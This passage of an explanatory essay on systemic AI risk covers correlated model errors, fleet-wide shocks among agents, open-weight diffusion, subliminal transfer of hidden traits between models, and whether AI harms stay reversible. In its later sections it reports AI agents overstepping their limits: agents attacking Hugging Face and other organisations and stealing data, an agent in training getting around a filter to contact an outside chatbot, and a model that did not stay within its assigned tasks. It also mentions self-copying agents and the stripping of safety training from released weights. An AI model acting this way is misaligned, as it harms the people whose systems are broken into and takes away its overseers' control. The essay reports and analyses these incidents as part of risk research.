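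The highest error correlations reported for leading models need the most caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Because the outcomes are the same for every forecaster, two who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, whatever they knew.

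A broader version of this objection applies to the whole literature. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), the amount of "excess" agreement researchers find depends on how they assume independent models would behave, and on which models and questions they include. If some questions are hard for all models, the models will fail on them together even if they haven't influenced one another. For instance, Kim and his co-authors' baseline treats all wrong answers as equally likely, which they rarely are. But if all the available models give a user the same bad advice, it makes no difference to the user whether the models learned it from the same text or the question is simply hard.

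The average correlation between models' errors may also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.46. A standard statistical model based on that correlation predicts that all 15 will be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%, 30 times as many. The true multiple is uncertain because this was only 16 of the 480 questions. The result is still a measured example of the problem in the table above, where one correlation was compatible with very different worst cases.

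These studies show that models fail on the same questions, but they don't measure whether the failures happen at the same time. Users ask different questions at different times, so a shared weakness in tax law would produce a few errors at a time over months. People could notice the early ones, as reactor operators sometimes did with faults that several plants shared. The errors would arrive together only if something made many users ask the same question at once, such as a market crash or a new disease.

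Shared judgment can also do harm without any such event. Kim and his co-authors simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs. In a further simulation where all the firms used the same model, applicants who were hired were more likely to get their preferred job, because the same people received several offers. In that case, correlation concentrated the harm on fewer people instead of increasing it for everyone.

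### A common shock in a fleet of agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turn the same idea into a theory of AI agents. Both work in the U.S. Federal Reserve System, but their August draft is preliminary and gives only their own views. They consider a "fleet" of agents built on one model. Part of each agent's loss is specific to that agent, and part comes from a shock common to the whole fleet, such as a bad update to the model.

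They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. For a very large fleet it equals

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

where M is the loss per agent when the shock occurs, p is the probability of the shock, 1 − τ is the share of cases that count as the worst, and μ is the average loss from everything else. (The formula holds when p is no larger than 1 − τ.) In their example, M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15, and the worst 5% of cases count. The shock is present in three-fifths of those cases, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an average loss of 0.18 over all cases. The size of the fleet does not appear in the formula, so adding agents cannot reduce the 0.75. Without the shock, the worst cases in a very large fleet would be hardly worse than the average one.

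A fault may also spread from one agent to another. Nagaraj and Lee find that, as with worms, a large outbreak is possible only if R, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the fault, is above 1. At R = 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups limits the outbreak to about 20% of the fleet if it starts in only one group.

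Separating the agents' computers and passwords may not be enough to isolate them, because agents can also persuade one another. If each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical attacks and 0.4 through persuasive messages, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can also pass on the technical attack. If it can pass on only the message, neither route's average exceeds 1 and the outbreak dies out.

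Their most striking claim concerns actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database. They argue that monitoring, later review and larger fleets all fail to lower the system-wide part of this risk, and that only prevention can. With their example numbers, the expected shortfall for such harm is

0.01 + 0.294 × g × (1 − c)

g is the share of agents exposed to the common shock, and c is the strength of prevention, from 0 (none) to 1 (the shock does not make the harmful action more likely). The 0.01 is the baseline risk without a shock, and it remains even when c is 1. With every agent exposed and no prevention, the result is 0.304.

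The claim about monitoring follows almost directly from the assumption that monitoring takes effect only after the irreversible action. That assumption is reasonable for a single agent, but in a fleet, people who see the first few agents fail can stop the others. Nagaraj and Lee allow for this through g, and give staged release as a way to reduce g. If a company tries an update on 1% of its agents and halts when they fail, the result drops to about 0.013. So "only prevention" has to include limiting how many agents are exposed at the same time, and that kind of prevention depends on somebody noticing the first failures.

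Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge other limits to their theory. It assumes that links between agents form at random and that the probability of the shock is known. Its numbers are all illustrative and do not come from any real group of agents. They call measuring the real values the central open problem, and note that a whole history may contain only one fleet-wide failure or none. The theory shows what would follow if agents shared a serious fault, but not how likely such a fault is. Its "irreversible" harms also include losses as small as a single payment, so most of them are far from ruinous.

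### Common exposure in finance

Finance is a special case because correlated failures there can propagate. If many funds use similar models and all sell the same shares, the price falls, which forces other investors to sell, even those who have never used AI.

The Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the European Union's watchdog for the financial system as a whole, published a report on AI in 2025. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine, in *AI and Systemic Risk*, summarise it with two co-authors from the ESRB's staff. The report examines how AI might worsen five known sources of financial crises:

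- liquidity mismatches, where a firm owes money sooner than it can raise it
- common exposures to the same risk
- connections between firms
- services that nobody can replace quickly
- debt

Similar models add to common exposures, and dependence on a few AI companies creates single points of failure. Automated trading leaves less time to interrupt a fall in prices. The committee also warns that good early results may lead people to trust the models too much.

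This classification of dangers includes no estimate of how likely they are. Its proposals mostly strengthen existing tools, such as automatic trading halts, capital requirements for banks, and emergency lending by central banks. These tools suit financial losses, which later income can make up for. Nagaraj and Lee point out that capital reserves cannot make up for harms that money cannot reverse. For example, the emergency lending that can end a panic cannot restore lost medical records.

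### What limits the damage

Competition among suppliers reduces correlated failure, and by a large factor if their faults are independent. Suppose the same million users are divided equally among four suppliers, each of which fails completely and independently on one day in 1,000. A quarter of a million users are then affected on about one day in 250, and all four suppliers fail together on one day in a trillion. But if the four also depend on one network company that fails on one day in 100,000, they fail together ten million times as often. The Cloudflare outage shows that such dependence exists. Buyers can reduce it only if they know about it, and a company choosing between ChatGPT and Claude would not normally ask who carries their traffic.

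Competition helps less against shared errors of judgment. At a correlation of 0.42, four suppliers would have 57% of the variance of one under the variance formula, and no number of suppliers would bring it below 42%. Choosing a different brand does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found in a small experiment that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than a checker from the same family did.

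Nagaraj and Lee also conjecture that agents built on entirely different models could still fail together if they copied one another more under pressure. In an experiment they cite, AI agents followed the crowd less often than finance professionals did, though nobody has yet tested agents under stress.

Staged updates are a stronger defence against sudden faults. CrowdStrike's file went to all its customers at once. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later adopted staged release for such files. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends it to AI developers too, and names correlated failures across high-stakes uses as a possible source of catastrophic harm. Staging works only if the fault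 appears before the next stage begins. A model that gives subtly bad medical advice, or that fails only in a rare situation, could pass every stage and reach everyone. Staging also doesn't help with a weakness that all current models already have and an attacker discovers later.

Human review reduces ordinary errors but is least dependable when a shared fault causes many failures at once. If reviewers catch 90% of failures, 100 of the usual 1,000 get through. If a shared fault made all million cases fail in one day, 100,000 would get through even if reviewers could examine every case. A team large enough to review only 2,000 cases a day would miss nearly all of them. Companies could instead program their systems to stop when the number of problems jumps, which doesn't require anyone to examine each case. That protects people only where stopping is safe, as it is for a shopping assistant but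 may not be for software that dispatches ambulances.

Quick repair is the best-supported of these defences, since both outages ended within hours or days. Repair limits how long the harm lasts, so it helps most when damage builds up over time and least when a single action does all of it. Six days without a booking system is expensive, so faster repair would save money, but it would not recover an irrevocable payment that agents had sent in the first minute. Users also need to manage without the system until it is repaired, and they may gradually lose that ability if they stop practising the work themselves.

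### How far AI resembles the potato

The Irish potato famine is the 2014 paper's example of the danger of monoculture. By the 1840s, about three million people in Ireland lived mainly on potatoes, and many grew a single variety, the Lumper. Farmers plant potatoes from pieces of tuber, so the plants were genetically almost identical. Late blight arrived in 1845 and destroyed up to half of that year's crop and most of the next year's. About a million people died in the resulting famine.

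Reliance on a few AI models arises in much the same way as reliance on the Lumper potato. The Lumper fed more people per acre than the alternatives, so each family had a good reason to plant it, just as each company has a good reason to buy the most accurate model. Nobody had to choose uniformity for the whole country. The finding that better models make more similar mistakes suggests that AI could also become uniform, even with many suppliers.

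The likeness is weaker in how the failure spreads. The potatoes shared a weakness to blight, but the blight still had to travel from field to field as windblown spores. A faulty AI update can reach every user in minutes, so in this respect AI is more exposed than the potato was.

A faulty AI model is much easier to repair than a blighted potato crop. Irish farmers could not alter a plant already in the ground, and breeders took decades to produce potatoes with useful resistance to blight. A developer can restore the previous day's version of a model within hours, using the same connections that delivered the fault. Most people can also do without AI for a week, whereas the Irish poor had no other food they could afford.

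An intelligent attacker would make the two cases more alike. Blight kept evolving and overcame several of the resistance genes that breeders introduced. An attacker who found a weakness shared by many models could likewise change the attack after each repair, and the harm would last as long as the attacker stayed ahead of the repairs.

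## Released model weights compared with gene flow

A developer can repair a faulty model within hours only if it controls every copy. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can store, alter and share the file, and the developer can no longer change or withdraw those copies. In this respect, released weights resemble a gene that has escaped into wild plants. But plants reproduce without help, whereas a person (or, so far only in tests, an AI agent) has to copy a model and find a computer that can run it.

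### How one model gives rise to others

The commonest way to make a derivative model is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. The new model starts with all of its parent's weights and changes them slightly, so it inherits most of what the parent could do, including faults that nobody has noticed. A cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

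W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

B and A are thin matrices, r is their "rank", and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. People often publish the correction by itself as an "adapter", which does nothing without the parent model.

Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. The compressed model behaves much like the original, with some loss of accuracy, and runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. It normally works only for models derived from the same base model, because otherwise weights at the same position in the two files have different functions.

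Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so it learns mainly the behaviour that appears in the examples. Paying customers can collect a closed model's answers, so they can also use distillation to create descendants of that model without its developer's approval.

People who hold a model's weights can remove its safety training, so a derivative may have its parent's abilities without its parent's refusals.

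### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of its smaller trees contains 147 models and begins with IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, yet the tree spans five generations. Some other lines run to nearly 40 generations. Because merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative, and adapters and quantized models seldom had descendants, the researchers studied inheritance only among fine-tuned models.

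They treated the descriptive tags on a model's page as its DNA. They counted how often each term appeared for each model, gave rare terms more weight, and scored the similarity between models' lists from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). Models from one family were more alike than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, whereas random copying errors would produce the opposite. If every child changed 10% of its traits at random, it would share 90% with its parent and only about 81% with a sibling. So the children must tend to change in the same direction.

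For a single kind of trait, the researchers measured change between parent and child as

1 − (traits in common / all traits that either one has)

A parent that lists English, French and German and a child that lists English, French and Spanish have two languages in common out of four, so the change is 50%. The main trends were these:

- Licences differed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and usually became less restrictive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, obliges people to pass on its terms, including limits on use. Its most frequent replacements were the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such limits, so some of these changes may breach the original terms.
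- Language support narrowed, mostly towards English alone.
- Documentation shrank to about half the parent's length, and about 30% of derivatives had text that software had generated automatically.

These findings describe the labels on model pages. Laufer and colleagues did not compare weights or behaviour, so a model whose page lists only English may still answer in French. Siblings may also look alike partly because popular fine-tuning software gives every model the same tags. The trees include only relationships that uploaders recorded. The trends still matter for safety, because warnings and limits on use tend to disappear from model pages as people modify the models, even though the modified weights keep most of the original's ability.

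The families have grown quickly since then. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). The totals probably differ mainly because the sources count different things as derivatives.

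Most of these models have very few users. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. The number of derivatives is therefore a better measure of how easily people can modify a model than of how many people a modified version affects.

### Traits that pass unnoticed

Some traits can pass from one model to another through text that appears unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues named this effect "subliminal learning" in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than it had before fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language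 Models* (2026) notes that undesirable behaviour can pass on in the same way. It also extends the finding to models that process images, and reports a stronger effect when the student trains on more of the teacher's data.

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Cloud and colleagues explain this by examining a single small step of training. Suppose that fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights away from the base by a small amount d, which includes whatever produced the love of owls. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's output changes its weights by approximately

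η × Jᵀ × J × d

where η is the size of the step and J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The overlap between this step and d is η × |J × d|², which cannot be negative. So whatever text the student imitates, the step does not take it away from the teacher's change, and usually takes it some way in the same direction. A student with a different base starts from unrelated weights, and the guarantee no longer holds. Real training takes many steps, so even with a shared base the argument makes the effect plausible rather than certain.

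Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, 8.9% of the Qwen model's answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves. After training, the share was 1% with a LoRA correction of rank 2, 50% at rank 32, and 10% at rank 512. In their animal experiments, the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. At rank 32, removing Qwen's default instructions after training cut the share from 50% to 13%.

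This limits the danger, though less than the word "artifact" suggests, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but Nief and colleagues could not examine that service because OpenAI does not disclose its method. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in Pythia-160M, a very small open model, and finds that longer training can strengthen the transfer but makes the student worse at handling language.

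The need for a common base resembles the need for pollen to land on a compatible plant. It also means that the tens of thousands of Qwen derivatives could pass hidden traits to one another if people train one on text from another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), however, cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits crossed between different base models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. None of the defences they tried could reliably detect the bias in the data. In the experiments described here, researchers planted the traits on purpose, and most were harmless preferences. The results therefore show that harmful traits could spread this way, but not how often they do.

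### How far the comparison with genes goes

Mutations in plants arise regardless of whether they are useful, and most have no effect or do harm. People, by contrast, change models for a purpose, which is why the family trees of models drift in consistent directions. Someone who wants a dangerous variant can therefore aim for it directly instead of waiting many generations for it to arise by chance. However, a dangerous variant will not necessarily appear just because many copies of a model exist, whereas a resistant weed may appear if farmers spray enough fields.

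Released weights need people and hardware to reproduce. Weights left on a disk do nothing, and few computers can run the largest models. The median model that people downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million parameters, though a minority of very large ones raised the mean to 20.8 billion. Hardware limits delay the spread of an ability more than they prevent it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match the performance of the best models.

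Selection is more similar in the two cases. A gene that helps a weed can spread even if it harms farmers, and a model becomes common if its users like it, even if it harms other people. Users have good reason to abandon a model that gives them wrong answers, but a model that helps them commit fraud may be popular for that reason.

Open models fall out of use faster than established plants die out. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A gene that gives no advantage can stay at the same frequency for generations, whereas a model with no advantage over its successors loses most of its users. The exceptions seem to be mostly small models for routine jobs. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a brief summary of the August report, reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most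 downloaded, and that models with under a billion parameters made up 83% of all-time downloads. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model was an explicit-image detector.

A model that has fallen out of use still exists, like a seed lying in the soil, except that a good copy of a file stays viable indefinitely. The risk it poses then depends on whether its abilities remain dangerous. A model that can exploit particular software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as people repair those flaws, but knowledge of how to make a poison does not go out of date in the same way.

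Released model weights most resemble an escaped gene in how hard they are to recall. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published the WizardLM-2 family of open-weight models, then withdrew it about a day later because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the files put copies back on Hugging Face. Four months later, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and users put up a mirror on the same site.

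A simple calculation shows why a recall is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy and that each, independently, has a 99% chance of deleting it when the developer asks. The chance that every copy disappears is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

Anyone with one surviving copy of the weights can restore the model exactly. The authorities could nearly eliminate StarLink maize because most American farmers buy new seed every year, but people who have downloaded a model's weights never need to replace them. Websites can still reduce casual use by making a withdrawn model harder to find, but this does little to stop someone determined to get it.

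### How long a capability stays confined

Closed developers usually reach a new level of ability first, and they can monitor that ability and withdraw it until an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were behind by an average of four months, or 8 points. Individual scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

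Estimates of the lag are somewhat longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on complete attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

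In October 2026, Epoch put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. The two organisations use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to assume that the gap is closing steadily.

A lag of a few months can be a large difference in ability when progress is fast. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking task that models can complete, in terms of how long a person would need. According to The Decoder, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months. Their ability relative to the best closed models is then

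2^(−lag / doubling time) = 2^(−5.7 / 5.7) = 1/2

so they can handle tasks about half as long. This helps to reconcile the short lags with other official findings. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, yet significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. A student can learn only from the answers it receives, and closed developers try to block answers that would help an attacker.

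An average lag is also of little use for predicting how soon open models will match a sudden jump. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would give open models the same ability between August and November, but AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match those gains.

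### Two readings for policy

On one reading, open weights fall on the same side of the 2014 test as engineered crops because a release cannot be undone. AISI describes the risk of misuse from a highly capable open-weight model as "persistent and irreversible", because its developer can no longer watch for abuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about safeguards. A company that has kept its weights private for too long can still publish them, but it cannot take them back if it publishes too soon.

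This reading is right about recall, but the 2014 test also requires a route to systemic ruin. Most models on Hugging Face would endanger no one even if they remained available forever. The argument would be much stronger for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since a single user could then cause harm far beyond the place where the model runs.

Supporters can answer that open release makes the whole system less fragile. If many organisations run their own variants, a bad update or an outage at one company no longer affects them all. AISI lists this independence among the benefits of open weights, along with privacy, adaptation to particular tasks, and safety research that requires access to the weights. Open models can also give smaller organisations affordable tools for defence. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2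 and $85 with the comparable Claude models. A hospital that could not afford a team of security experts might use such a model to look for weaknesses in its systems.

The claim about monoculture is only partly convincing. Running one's own copy protects against faults that arrive through a central update, but not against a weakness in the base model, which fine-tuning may leave in every descendant. The more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen are therefore more like many fields of related potatoes than many different crops. If someone finds a flaw in the base model, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't install it for anyone. Several independently trained open models would provide more diversity than any number of variants of one model.

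The claim about defence depends on whether attackers or defenders can act faster. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had used repairs to the Firefox browser, which the developers had published but users had not yet received, to build working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A defender with the same model could find the same flaws but still had to get the repair onto millions of machines, while an attacker needed only one machine without it.

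AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses first. By that reasoning, delaying a release can be worthwhile even if open models eventually catch up. A lag of four to seven months is long enough to fix a browser, but much of the equipment in hospitals and factories goes unpatched for years.

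## The case that AI harms stay contained and reversible

Most people use the strongest AI models through a service that runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer keeps control it would lose by releasing the weights. Some researchers go further and expect AI's failures to stay mostly local, as reactor accidents have, because people adopt powerful technologies slowly and with safeguards. Developers repeatedly stopped work on their most advanced models in 2026, which supports part of this case. But several of these stops came after AI agents had already broken into other organisations, and switching a system off does not undo the harm it has caused.

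### The four premises

The best-known statement of the case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic government action. They offer this as the median outcome and admit that they cannot be certain of it. A normal technology can still have large effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

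The case for contained and reversible harm needs four premises:

1. A new ability affects the world only when people adopt it, and adoption is slow.
2. A developer can alter or withdraw a model that it hosts.
3. Harm has to pass through institutions that have their own defences.
4. People have found and repaired the failures so far.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the premise about adoption with a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that mistakes are harder to spot in complicated models. The health software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already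 prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already worked out.

Adoption was slow even for technologies that plainly worked. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around the production line. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades. Slow adoption gives everyone else time to learn from the first failures, which makes local harm tolerable under the 2014 test.

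Demonstrations can also make a technology look readier than it is. In May 2026, Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods.

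Besides central withdrawal, Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind controls such as audits, limits on what a system can access, circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong, and designs that let people undo its actions. They do not recommend having a person approve every action, because the reviewer would either approve actions with little scrutiny or lose business to a less careful competitor.

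Their example of outside defences is a fraudulent email. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive message from a criminal's, so its refusals provide little protection. But a criminal's message still has to get past spam filters, browser warnings and trained staff. Likewise, somebody who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

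Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of AI accidents to that of nuclear power and reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. The harm from unsafe reactors fell mainly on the countries that ran them, so governments had no reason to compete by lowering safety standards. The comparison therefore puts AI accidents on the local side of the 2014 test. It doesn't cover military AI, which they exclude, or deliberate misuse, which they treat separately.

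Proponents of this view cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as evidence that harms can be repaired. American share prices fell suddenly, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new automatic halts to trading. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), adds the history of computer worms. Early worms did billions of dollars of damage, and people responded with better patching, safer browsers and payments for reporting flaws instead of restricting access to computers.

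Others share this outlook. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly praises Narayanan and Kapoor for questioning the idea that AI is unprecedented. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026), a columnist notes that AI may be solving open problems in mathematics, but that their own bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer. A favourable review in the law journal Jotwell adds that the argument does not count against laws on present harms, such as misinformation or lost jobs.

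Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some exceptions. A company could become so large that its failure causes widespread harm, for example if one misbehaving agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. They see this as a reason to prevent such concentration. They also mention an agent that escapes and copies itself, but they consider that risk speculative.

### What developers stopped in 2026

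The clearest evidence for the second premise is that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed several large pieces of work in the three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks (announced 18 August) |
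| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External tests of hacking skills, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments (announced 31 August) |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards (announced by 25 September) |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved (reported 28 September) |

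OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI's August pauses ended on schedule, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI set a condition rather than a date for ending its September pause. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks.

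These decisions were expensive, and no law required them. The shelved release also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system has to behave well in minor settings before anyone trusts it with important ones. The developer found a problem in testing and never released the model to the public.

The attack on Hugging Face took longer to trace than to stop. It began on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) dates OpenAI's public confirmation to the next day.

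The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, describes a similar delay in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). In exercises from April and June 2025, participants acted out a loss of control at an AI company. The exercises indicated that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

Some other responses took longer, and some were faster. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of them, though it may have discovered them some time before announcing them. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. On that account, the response would have taken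 days. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, which would mean a delay of weeks.

Whether nine days is a long time depends on how the damage grows. If it doubles every d days, a delay of t days multiplies it by

2^(t/d)

If damage doubles every nine days, a nine-day delay doubles the total. If it doubles every three days, the same delay multiplies the total by eight, and if it doubles every day, by 512. The July attack did not keep growing, so the delay mattered little. The same delay could determine the outcome against a self-copying model with a reproduction number well above 1.

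The pauses also did not fix the underlying problem at once. A pause only gives a developer time to find the cause of a failure. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the agent got around the filter 23 days later.

One company's pause also does not bind its competitors. More than 1,250 AI researchers signed an open letter asking for the option to slow down. They warned that the tools to slow the whole field deliberately do not yet exist, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* (2026). Checking that others have stopped is also hard. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* (2026) observes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

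### Where withdrawal stops working

OpenAI could end the July attack by shutting down its own machines because the agents' weights never left them, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. It could not have shut down copies running elsewhere.

Withdrawing a model centrally also loses its value once an open-weight model catches up, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the gap is "at most a few months". Unlike those who want to restrict models, they conclude that because restriction can gain only a few months, society should put its effort into defences that work whoever has the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They call this resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

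That is a reasonable policy, but it weakens part of the case for reversibility, because planning defences to work after everyone has the model means accepting that its spread is permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments' record on resilience has been "underwhelming", and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Their third premise therefore describes defences that richer institutions have and poorer ones may have to build in the time available.

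Even where a developer keeps the weights, it may hesitate to use the off switch. Suppose that stopping a service costs C and that carrying on has a probability p of causing harm H. A developer that weighs the two equally will stop only if

p > C / H

If the possible harm is $10 billion and a stoppage costs $10 million, a 0.1% suspicion of harm is enough to justify stopping the service. Once businesses rely on the service so much that a stoppage costs $1 billion, the developer needs to think the harm is at least 10% likely. Dependence therefore delays withdrawal even if the developer remains fully able, technically, to withdraw the service. The 2026 pauses mostly affected training and unreleased models, where C was the developer's own lost time, so they are weaker evidence that a developer would withdraw a model that hospitals and banks use every hour.

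The developer may also bear most of C while strangers bear most of H, which makes the developer even slower to stop. A law could change that. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by two members of the US Congress, which would require companies to be able to turn their systems off quickly.

Finally, switching off a system does not undo its past actions. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that the attacker in July stole data. Hugging Face could fix the vulnerability, but nobody can take back what the attacker has already read. Nagaraj and Lee's distinction between harms that monitoring can limit and harms that only prevention can stop applies here. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to make actions reversible helps with some harms. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour before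 sending them, and a company could keep deleted files for a month, but delays like these can't help once a secret has leaked.

### How fast adoption is

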